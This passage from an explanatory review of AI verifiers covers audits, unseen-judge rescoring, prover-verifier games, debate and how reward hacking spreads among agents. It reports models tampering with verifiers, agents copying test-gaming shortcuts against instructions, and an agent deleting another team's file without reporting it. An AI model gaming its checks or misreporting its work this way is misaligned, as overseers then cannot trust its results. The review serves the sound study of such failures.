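The formal guarantee requires accurate audits that cover every accepted error the executor produces, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards errors. If the correction also stays effective throughout training, the wrong share at time *t* satisfies

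*q*(*t*) ≤ e^(−*λκt*) *q*(0) + (*D* / 4*λκ*)(1 − e^(−*λκt*))

Here *λ* is the strength of the correction, *κ* is how effectively it acts on accepted errors, and *D* is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier pushes towards them. The contribution of the initial errors fades exponentially. Some errors may remain if the verifier keeps pushing towards them, but a stronger or more effective correction lowers the limit on how many.

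Auditing everything would usually be too expensive, so Moya and colleagues also tested random audits. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, each error found counts as four. The estimated correction is then right on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be in the wrong direction. The guarantee doesn't cover answers that have no chance of being audited.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier accepting every correct answer. If it rejects some, those answers may become rarer during training, and the agent's overall accuracy can fall even while the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers.

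### Ninety-five per cent correct with 72 audits

Moya and colleagues then tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given table. All 12 digits of the result had to be right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint that had the correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so if the model copied the hint, the verifier accepted a wrong answer.

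The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning using GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, with 16 answers per round. The table gives average results on new tasks over five runs, as percentages of all answers.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
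|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Unprojected correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

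The verifier's acceptance rate was almost the same with and without audits, although correctness differed by more than 90 percentage points. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave nearly the same result as auditing all of them, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293.

The projection produced faster gains but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of tasks after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

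This was a favourable case for audits because there was one obvious exploit, it was available on every prompt, and a program could label each answer perfectly. When an error makes up only 1% of accepted answers, 72 random audits will miss it about half the time. If training makes the error more common, audits become more likely to find it, but a rare and serious error could remain hidden.

Auditors can also share the verifier's blind spot, for instance if they too try only orders with commas in the names.

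### Scoring the work again with unseen verifiers

A less resource-intensive way to get more information is to rescore the executor's work with verifiers that played no part in its training. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) propose doing this at every checkpoint. The training verifier selects the attempts that pass, a panel of unseen verifiers judges them, and the developer records the share that the panel rejects. The exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues measured is a similar figure for newly credited criteria.

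Wan and colleagues also propose measuring what share of the training gain appears in the panel's scores. If the training verifier's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.90 while the panel's rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the ratio is a quarter (0.10 / 0.40). A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training score rose. The ratio is unreliable when the training gain is small, so they recommend reporting both gains as well. They note that nobody has yet applied this kind of test to learned verifiers in robotics.

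*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used rescoring on a language model, Qwen3-8B, trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the model had never trained against, scored the same answers to difficult HealthBench questions. The unseen judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the unseen judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

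The direction of the two curves is more informative than the distance between them. If the unseen judge were always 10 points too strict, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge whose errors change as the answers change could still produce opposite trends. So they also examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. Both suggested that the executor had learned template-like shortcuts.

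Rescoring can also reveal differences between training methods that do not appear in the reward. The method that the paper is named after ignores a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the executor cannot rely on any one of them. In the science runs, the average reward late in training, measured on the full rubric, was 94.8% without this method and 95.7% when it dropped about half the criteria. The unseen judge's scores were 50.4% and 57.4%. Those scores still fell from their peak in both runs, so the method reduced the problem but did not remove it.

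Yang and colleagues used the unseen judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Since its scores are not part of the reward, training does not directly push the executor to exploit the unseen judge's mistakes. Developers reintroduce some of that pressure if they use the scores to choose among many checkpoints or training runs.

It is sensible to start by auditing work that the panel rejects. Some audits should also cover work that every verifier has accepted, because rescoring cannot reveal flaws that both the panel and the training verifier miss.

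## Verifiers that are retrained, and verifiers with a proof of soundness

When an audit shows that a verifier has begun to reward wrong work, developers can retrain it as the executor changes, or replace it with one that has a proof of soundness. *Soundness* is a limit on how often the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the executor does. Retraining suits almost any task but provides no such guarantee, and a proof of soundness covers only precisely stated claims.

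### The case against fixed rewards

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as executors become more capable. People often cannot state all their requirements until they see a result that misses one, so any verifier leaves gaps that training can exploit. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the executor improves.

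Its main evidence comes from training a Qwen model to repair real software, with test suites as the verifier. The team had already closed some obvious leaks, for instance by deleting later changes from the projects' histories. Still, 4% of runs found a copy of the finished repair, and 72% of those runs passed the tests, compared with 60% of all runs.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads each run's record and lowers the reward when it finds a listed shortcut. Between stretches of training, a reviewing agent searches recent runs for new shortcuts and adds the recurring ones to the list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

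| Share of runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no listed shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, listed shortcut used | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the monitor had made the model worse.

The same monitor shaped the training and decided which runs counted as free of shortcuts, so the rise from 40.2% to 60.5% could partly reflect an executor learning shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. The team also compared an updated monitor with no monitor, but without a run in which the list stayed the same, it is impossible to tell how much the updates mattered.

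*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compared frozen and updated verifiers. With a frozen verifier, the executor kept improving, but the verifier's error rate rose, perhaps partly because stronger executors make mistakes that are harder to spot. When both models learned together, the error rate fell, and results were better on all five benchmarks than with a frozen verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier without reference answers whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

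Changing a verifier can also make it worse. The Qwen Team wrote five versions of the instructions for an agent that evaluates whole software projects. Between the first and fourth versions, the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best project rose from 58% to 67%. The fifth version added more rules, and the share fell to 60%.

The claim that no fixed reward lasts is also too broad. The team supports it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program behaves as intended. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case. It can avoid accepting any incorrect program by rejecting all programs that come without a proof it can check, though this also rejects some correct ones.

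### How a prover-verifier game works

A *prover-verifier game* trains the verifier on mistakes that another model makes on purpose. The best-known version for language models comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, 2024). A prover, which corresponds to the executor, writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. For each problem, the prover receives one of two roles at random. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct if the prover is *helpful* and wrong if it is *sneaky*.

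In the shop's case, the sneaky prover would earn its reward by writing a convincing patch that loses some orders. The developers can tell the patch is wrong by comparing its output with the correct file. They then use the patch to train the next verifier to reject similar ones.

The reward that worked best depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem. If a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gets +0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is incorrect, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores no better than average.

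The theory behind the game describes an *equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover responds as well as it can. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium is equivalent to two properties holding together:

- *Completeness*: the helpful prover always writes a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
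- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write.

The argument for soundness is that if the verifier accepted a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would find and use it. The verifier would then lose reward, so it would have done better to commit to a different way of scoring.

The proof assumes that the prover can choose any possible solution and always finds the best one, but real training searches only a small fraction of the possible solutions. A sneaky prover may stop improving because the verifier has no weaknesses left, or because the prover has failed to find the ones that remain. Kirchner and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

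### Robustness over rounds and by verifier size

Their experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a verifier, then trained a prover against it. Both models started every round from their original weights. The only change between rounds was the addition of solutions from earlier provers to the verifier's training data.

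The researchers tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers in three ways and counting the steps until each got wrong solutions past the verifier. The number of steps generally rose over five rounds. A smaller verifier, pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, remained open to two of the three attacks until round 4. Against a larger one, pretrained with a hundredth, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one.

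But a verifier of the same size as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the sneaky prover could more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable.

The choice of reward also mattered. A reward that put the prover's role ahead of persuasion made sneaky provers faster, not slower, between rounds 1 and 3. This is probably because the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning much about correctness.

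The researchers also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Over the rounds, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the result for the sneaky prover came from a pilot study with design flaws. Because it had to write for a weak verifier, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

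In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided that loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's work between two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. The sneaky translator, which tries to fool the verifier, needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

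That is limited evidence about robustness, because it covers only two rounds with small models. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

### Correcting a verifier against outcomes

A simpler approach, without a sneaky prover, is for the developer to run some of the executor's current work, see whether it succeeds, and retrain the verifier on the results. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared this with two fixed verifiers in a very small setting. Each of 40 tasks had a hidden four-step program, built from six operations such as "add 1" and "multiply by 3". The executor was a search procedure looking for a program with the same outputs. At each of 250 search steps, it tried 16 small changes and kept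 the one the verifier scored highest.

| Verifier | True reward at the end |
|---|---|
| Sound: runs the program on eight inputs | 0.869 |
| Learned, then frozen | 0.178 |
| Learned, then corrected against outcomes | 0.297 |

The true reward is the share of the eight inputs on which the program gives the right output, so the sound verifier measures it exactly. The learned verifier predicted it from the program's length and which operations appeared. The search found a weakness in the frozen version within about 15 steps and kept exploiting it. For the corrected version, after every 25 steps the researchers ran 25 of the programs the search had visited and retrained the verifier on the results.

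Correction raised the true reward by two-thirds but closed only a small part of the gap to the sound verifier. This is to be expected because the corrected verifier still judged programs by their operations without running them, and more labels cannot train a verifier to make a distinction it cannot represent.

Larger tests with about 10 billion possible programs gave similar results. Three search methods found programs that the frozen verifier overrated by 0.26 to 0.28, and correction reduced this error to between 0 and 0.04. One search method detected each correction and switched to programs that nobody had yet run, but its scores did not stay inflated either. With another method, correction did not raise the true reward. The researchers traced this to the search comparing new programs with an out-of-date score, and fixing that fault restored the benefit.

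Reddy M and Karmakar then used reinforcement learning to train a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on short Python problems, for 400 steps under each of four rewards. In two of these runs, they retrained the verifier every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent answers.

| Reward | Verifier's final score | True score on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Verifier corrected by a language-model judge | 0.530 | 0.288 |
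| Verifier corrected by running the tests | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The true score under the frozen verifier had reached 0.617 before collapsing. These are single runs, and the researchers chose a weak verifier so that the collapse would be visible on a small scale. Still, the two corrected runs differ only in where the labels came from, so comparing them isolates the value of real outcomes.

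### When both sides learn together

The two sides of such a game can cycle, each responding to the other's last move, without either improving. Suppose the shop's verifier has time for only one test, on names or on addresses, and the executor neglects one of the two. If the verifier tests names, the executor neglects addresses. When the verifier switches to addresses, the executor neglects names, and the verifier switches back. Choosing the test at random would end the cycle and catch the fault half the time, but the lasting solution is to run both tests.

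Retraining a verifier makes no lasting progress if it forgets old exploits as it learns new ones. Kirchner and colleagues guarded against this by giving every earlier round equal weight in the verifier's training data. Kim and Lee also kept old examples but gave each round twice the weight of the one before. After ten rounds, the original translator's solutions would make up only about one in 2,000 examples. Their experiment was too short to show whether that is enough to prevent forgetting. The loops that repair test programs have an advantage, since a line of code that blocks an exploit stays in place until somebody removes it.

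The executor and verifier can also drift away from the truth together. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment, the verifier kept changing to better match the judge's labels, which differed from the real test results by 0.32 on average. The executor learned to exploit some of that difference, and by the end of the run its answers had shrunk to about 24 tokens, compared with 44 when the labels came from tests.

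Retraining needs a source of truth that the executor cannot influence. Both prover-verifier games used known answers, and the corrected verifiers used the results of running programs. Where neither is available, audits can provide one. Retraining on the verifier's own verdicts adds no information from such a source, so the proofs about the training record also apply to it.

It is hard to know which outcomes to check. In the small setting, 150 labels on programs the verifier had ranked highest helped more than 1,500 labels on random programs. This advantage disappeared on real Python code, and the researchers could not establish why. In the reinforcement learning run, the verifier's error on the labelled answers had almost no relation to how far the verifier was overrating the executor, so the error did not give the warning of gaming that they had hoped for.

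What the verifier learns from the labels also matters. Suppose a judge gives the names-only patch 9 points and the complete patch 8. If the developer notices that the judge's scores are too high on average and subtracts 2 from each, the scores become more accurate, but the wrong patch still scores higher. In tests with real judges, a similar correction reduced the average error but made the most overrated answers even more overrated.

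### What a proof of soundness adds

Kirchner and colleagues could test soundness only against the attacks they tried, whereas a proof of soundness covers every possible attack. A false-accept rate reflects only the mistakes that executors happen to make.

A weak verifier can get such a guarantee from an *interactive proof*, which computer scientists began to study in the 1980s. In a standard example, the verifier is colour-blind and the prover claims that two otherwise identical pens have different colours.

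1. The verifier shows the prover both pens, then hides them behind its back.
2. It tosses a coin in secret to decide whether to swap them.
3. It shows the pens again and asks whether it swapped them.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

If the colours differ, the prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, nothing it can see depends on the coin, so it can only guess. It then passes all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts, however capable it is and however well it knows the procedure.

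A lucky pass is of almost no use in training, because the next coin tosses are independent of the last. But the limit on the chance of a false claim passing applies to each attempt separately. With 20 rounds, an executor that makes a million attempts has about a 61% chance of getting at least one false claim through. Using 40 rounds reduces that chance to below one in a million, so developers should account for the length of training when they set the limit.

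This example depends on the verifier's secret randomness. A fixed set of test orders gives no such protection, because the executor can learn the orders.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called a *kernel* checks each step. If the rules are consistent and the kernel has no bugs, it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Training the executor to pass this check then only helps it find valid proofs, however many attempts it makes.

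The guarantee covers the kernel but not the software around it. In the Lean case described earlier, the submitted files switched off the essential check, so the kernel's soundness did not help. Reddy M and Karmakar rate formal kernels as the only existing source of reward that is detailed, sound and robust under optimisation, but note that kernels can check only what people can express formally. A kernel cannot check whether an explanation is clear or a drug target is promising, because nobody has defined those qualities formally.

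### Debate and obfuscated arguments

*Debate* is an attempt to extend this kind of guarantee to questions that need human judgement. In the original proposal (Irving et al., 2018), one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. They break the dispute into smaller claims until a person can settle one directly. Suppose the executor says its export script works. The opponent names an order that it believes goes missing, the executor traces how the script handles that order, and the opponent disputes one line of the trace. The person then has to judge only that line.

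This works if the honest side can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides know that a flaw exists but neither can locate it. An example is a debate about a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. One of those assertions is false, but the opponent cannot tell which one to challenge.

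In their solution, the prover still splits its claim into parts, but the opponent, now an *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and marks the estimate for it as too high or too low. The larger the error in that estimate, the larger the prover's reward.

Suppose a claim has four parts, one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 25% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.25. If the prover splits that part in the same way, the next error is about 0.06. The prover gains little because it cannot find the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward in this way, on average over questions, without needing vastly more computing power. The computing power needed rises about eightfold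 with each extra part, so each claim can have only a few parts.

The drawback is that some correct arguments fail. If a conclusion depends on every part being right, modest doubts about each part are enough to defeat it. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion survives such doubts. For example, if two-thirds of studies favour a drug, the majority survives unless at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong. The original version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the authors found and fixed.

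*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result so that it holds for every question, not just on average. In its protocol, the opponent can object that an argument is too fragile or choose one part to dispute. If the prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion but most do not, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If the prover instead claims that 50 papers support it, a single false claim could change the result, so the opponent can win by objecting that the argument is too fragile.

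Each claim may need its own argument. With five levels of such arguments, a single debate has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom, so catching a dishonest prover 95% of the time takes roughly 3,000 debates. Checking every branch instead would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol that only asks people questions and uses their answers can do substantially better.

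All of this theory defines truth by the person's answers. If people consistently misjudge some kind of final question, a dishonest prover can steer the debate towards it, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Experiments with real judges are therefore a separate test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate improved people's judgements on ten scientific and technological questions. Its effects on weaker language models acting as judges ranged from significant improvements to declines.

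Training usually needs model judges, because people are too slow and expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when a weaker model's verdict serves as the reward. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though all four succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

### An attacker that knows the whole verifier

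Soundness can also apply to actions. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let an untrusted model plan the charging of a home battery several hours ahead. A verifier simulates each action and stops at the first one that would break a physical limit. Another check estimates whether the plan costs too much. The system carries out the longest part of the plan that passes both checks. If no part passes, a slower, trusted program chooses the next action.

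When the system carried out plans from a language model with 12 billion parameters without these checks, it broke a limit in 98% of trials. With the checks, it never did. The researchers then built an attacker using knowledge of the verifier, the cost estimates and the physics. At every step, the attacker made a new plan to cause the worst violation it could. Without the checks, it broke a limit in every trial, both with the battery and when scheduling power stations. With them, it never broke one. The system rejected the attacker's plan at every step and used the trusted program instead, which took extra time.

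The zero follows from the design, since the system carries out only actions that the verifier has approved. The experiment mainly confirms that the software matches the proof. Costs are less well protected, because the second check relies on a learned estimate. One attacker, whose plans had no cost limit, exceeded the intended budget for the power-station task without breaking any physical limit.

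Zhou and colleagues explain why a learned score should not also be used to enforce the physical limits. If the score can be wrong by 0.1, an action that falls 0.05 short of the safe threshold may still appear safe. An ordinary plan might rarely come that close to the threshold, but an attacker will aim for actions that do.

### The statement and the model of the world

An executor facing a sound verifier can still game whatever the verifier's guarantee takes as given, which for a formal proof includes the statement being proved. The executor could give a valid proof that every order with a comma in the customer's name reaches the file, while its script still loses orders with commas in the address. It could also give a valid proof that "if the script finishes, the file contains every order" by writing a script that never finishes. An executor that is allowed to write or choose the statement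 can pick one that is easy to prove.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that theories of supervising stronger AI systems generally assume there is some way to certify a correct solution. That assumption is reasonable for a scheduling problem with fixed limits, but not for much of the work people want from agents.

Other guarantees depend on a model of the world. The battery verifier's guarantee assumes that its model of the battery is accurate and that a safe action is always available. If the battery has aged and holds less charge than the model predicts, an approved plan could still break a limit. The researchers added random errors to the verifier's predictions and saw no violations, but an executor in training could learn to exploit a consistent error. In the shop's case, a proof might assume that the owner's spreadsheet program separates columns at commas.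 If the program uses semicolons instead, the owner will see a garbled file even though the proof is correct.

Running the work and observing the outcome avoids some of these assumptions but introduces others. Reddy M and Karmakar note that an executor could interfere with the equipment that measures outcomes, delay results that would count against it, or make only claims that are easy to confirm.

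Developers can test a formal statement before they rely on it, for example by checking that it rules out patches they know are wrong. They will probably have to revise it when they find that it allows a new kind of error. Revising it is also a form of retraining, but a person can read and correct a statement of a few lines much more easily than the weights of a learned verifier.

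## Long agent runs and the behaviour of current models

An executor that retries until its work passes puts optimisation pressure on the verifier, even though the executor's weights never change. This pressure can become heavy in long runs, where agents may also remember what passed and share it with others.

### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a verifier accepts all correct work and 2% of wrong work, and each attempt is correct with probability *c*. On any attempt, the run ends with correct work with probability *c* and with wrong work with probability 0.02(1 − *c*). The share of final results that are wrong is therefore

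0.02(1 − *c*) / (*c* + 0.02(1 − *c*))

| Attempts that are correct | Final results that are wrong | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2 |
| 10% | 15% | 8 |
| 2% | 49% | 25 |
| 1% | 66% | 34 |

The verifier is the same in every row. In the last row, it receives 99 wrong answers for each right one and accepts about two of them, so about two-thirds of the final results are wrong. Halving its false-accept rate to 1% would still leave half of them wrong.

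The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the chance of success stays the same, and that the executor keeps retrying until the verifier accepts. If the verifier also rejected half of the correct work, the share of accepted work that is wrong would rise from 66% to 80%. A limit on retries doesn't change that share, but it reduces how much wrong work gets through. With at most three attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the verifier accepts a wrong result on about 6% of tasks and a right one on 3%, and the other 91% end without an accepted result.

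Developers who can audit only some results can also use the number of attempts to choose which ones. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 50% success rate and half have a 1% success rate. Among results accepted on the first attempt, about 5% are wrong. Among those accepted on the eleventh, about 65% are wrong, because nearly all the easy tasks have finished by then. Results that took many attempts are therefore a good place to start.

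### What feedback changes

An executor that keeps making the same mistake gets the same verdict each time, so retrying adds little risk until it tries something different. Feedback encourages it to try something different, which can make the final results more or less reliable. If feedback raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, the share of wrong final results falls from 66% to 28%. If the executor instead learns from feedback how to avoid the verifier's objections, and the false-accept rate rises from 2% to 10%, the share rises from 66% to 91%.

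Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, observed the harmful kind of learning in released models. They trained small open models on programming problems until the models learned to submit code that tampered with the verifier. They then showed other models some of the accepted programs, presented as a teammate's work on different problems. A stricter checker that was not used in training helped confirm which passes were false.

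After seeing ten such programs, GPT-5.5 gamed the verifier in only 0.4% of its first attempts. But among runs whose first attempt failed, it gamed the verifier at least once in 25% when it could see the test errors and revise its code. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 4% and 19%. The second figures cover only problems the model failed at first, and they include several attempts at each problem, so feedback alone doesn't explain the increase. Still, testing only first attempts would have missed most of this behaviour.

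Hu and colleagues also had separate model verifiers review the code before accepting it. The verifiers blocked most of the gamed programs, but most verifiers accepted more of these programs when shown that the tests had passed. Even verifiers that accepted almost no gamed programs rejected some genuine solutions.

### How accepted shortcuts spread

An agent can also learn a shortcut from work that a verifier has already accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6-Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and report any task they could not complete, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

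Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rules. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents broke the rules after seeing a shortcut that the tests had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

These teams built up their own records, so the agents that saw a shortcut may have been working on problems where shortcuts were easier to find. In another experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted shortcuts each record contained. With one accepted shortcut in the record instead of none, the share of GPT-5.6-Luna agents that broke the rules rose from 44% to 96%. For GPT-4.1 it went from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6-Terra copied least of the three, but its share still rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the shortcut it saw, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

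One sentence in the team instructions is probably why the 44% is so much higher than the rate for agents working alone. The sentence said that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 broke the rules, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Agents copied shortcuts even after a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, a reviewer model approved only 1 of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the shortcut in the record used one themselves. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents broke the rules if the record labelled the shortcut as accepted, compared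 with 20% if it had no label. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

The spread also depended on the task. Vaid placed one rule-breaking agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, without warnings, the share of agents breaking the rules rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents broke them.

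### When copying grows and when it fades

Hu and colleagues derived a condition that helps explain such differences:

1. Each agent sees *k* accepted programs as examples, and a small share *x* of all accepted programs are gamed. The chance that an agent sees a gamed one is then about *kx*.
2. An agent that sees one gamed example copies the method successfully with probability *θ*, so about *kxθ* of all new attempts are gamed.
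3. Agents that see only honest examples solve the problem with probability *u*.
4. The gamed share of newly accepted programs is therefore about *kxθ*/*u*, which is *kθ*/*u* times the previous share.

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 0.6 if agents solve 80% of problems honestly, so the shortcut fades, but it is 2.5 if they solve only 20%, so the shortcut spreads. As in the retry calculation, the danger grows as honest success becomes rarer. Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no honest solution could pass. The derivation assumes that agents draw their examples at random and game the verifier only after seeing a gamed program, and it holds only while gamed programs are rare.

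In tests with chains of agents, each learning from the previous one's accepted programs, honest solutions generally made the shortcut less common across the full set of problems. On problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro usually failed, one kind of shortcut became more common after the agent that introduced it had left. Comments defending the shortcut also became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain. When an agent combined programs from several teammates, it made a large difference if at least one program from an honest teammate had passed. The final program then almost never used a shortcut.

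### Coverage as tasks and tools grow

Longer tasks can weaken a verifier even if no agent learns a shortcut, because a fixed number of tests covers less of a larger job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The executor could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

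Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

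The executors revised their programs repeatedly using the visible tests, but this did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened. One executor that had to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes honest failures. A weak model may try to make the features work together and fail. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. The gap is therefore better evidence of how many errors the visible tests miss than of how often executors game them.

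The underlying problem is that the number of connections between parts grows faster than the number of parts. In SpecBench, the longest tasks had about nine times as much code as the shortest, but almost the same average number of visible tests (54 and 53). The same applies to an agent's tools. With 10 tools, there are 100 possible two-step sequences, including those that use the same tool twice, and with 40 tools there are 1,600. If a developer writes ten checks for each tool, the total rises from 100 to 400, but the average falls from one check per sequence to one for every four sequences. The average is even lower for longer sequences.

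This argument is weaker when only the result matters. A test that compares the shop's exported file with the correct one works however many tools the executor used to produce it. But more tools create more possible side effects. If the executor can email customers and modify orders as well as edit the script, the file could be correct even though customers received the wrong messages.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A verifier that measured only free space would have accepted the work.

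Limiting what each tool can do reduces the number of side effects to check. Comparing the whole workspace before and after a run can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, though something still has to decide which changes were acceptable.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model and keeping the versions that score highest. This selection changes how the agent approaches future tasks, again without training the model. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes reward hacking as a central failure of systems that repeatedly improve code. The study measured it across thousands of runs by three leading models on GPU programs and algorithms, and tested the code on a separate set of real tasks.

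Selecting agents for high scores doesn't always make them more likely to game their checks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured gaming on KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs described earlier, which was not used to select the agents. The starting agent gamed the benchmark in 55% of cases, a later version in 39% and the latest in 32%. An agent designed by people also gamed it in 39%. The study could not identify which changes caused the decline, and 32% is still high. The result may also depend on the score used for selection, since a score that is easier to inflate could favour agents that inflate it.

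### How often current models game their checks

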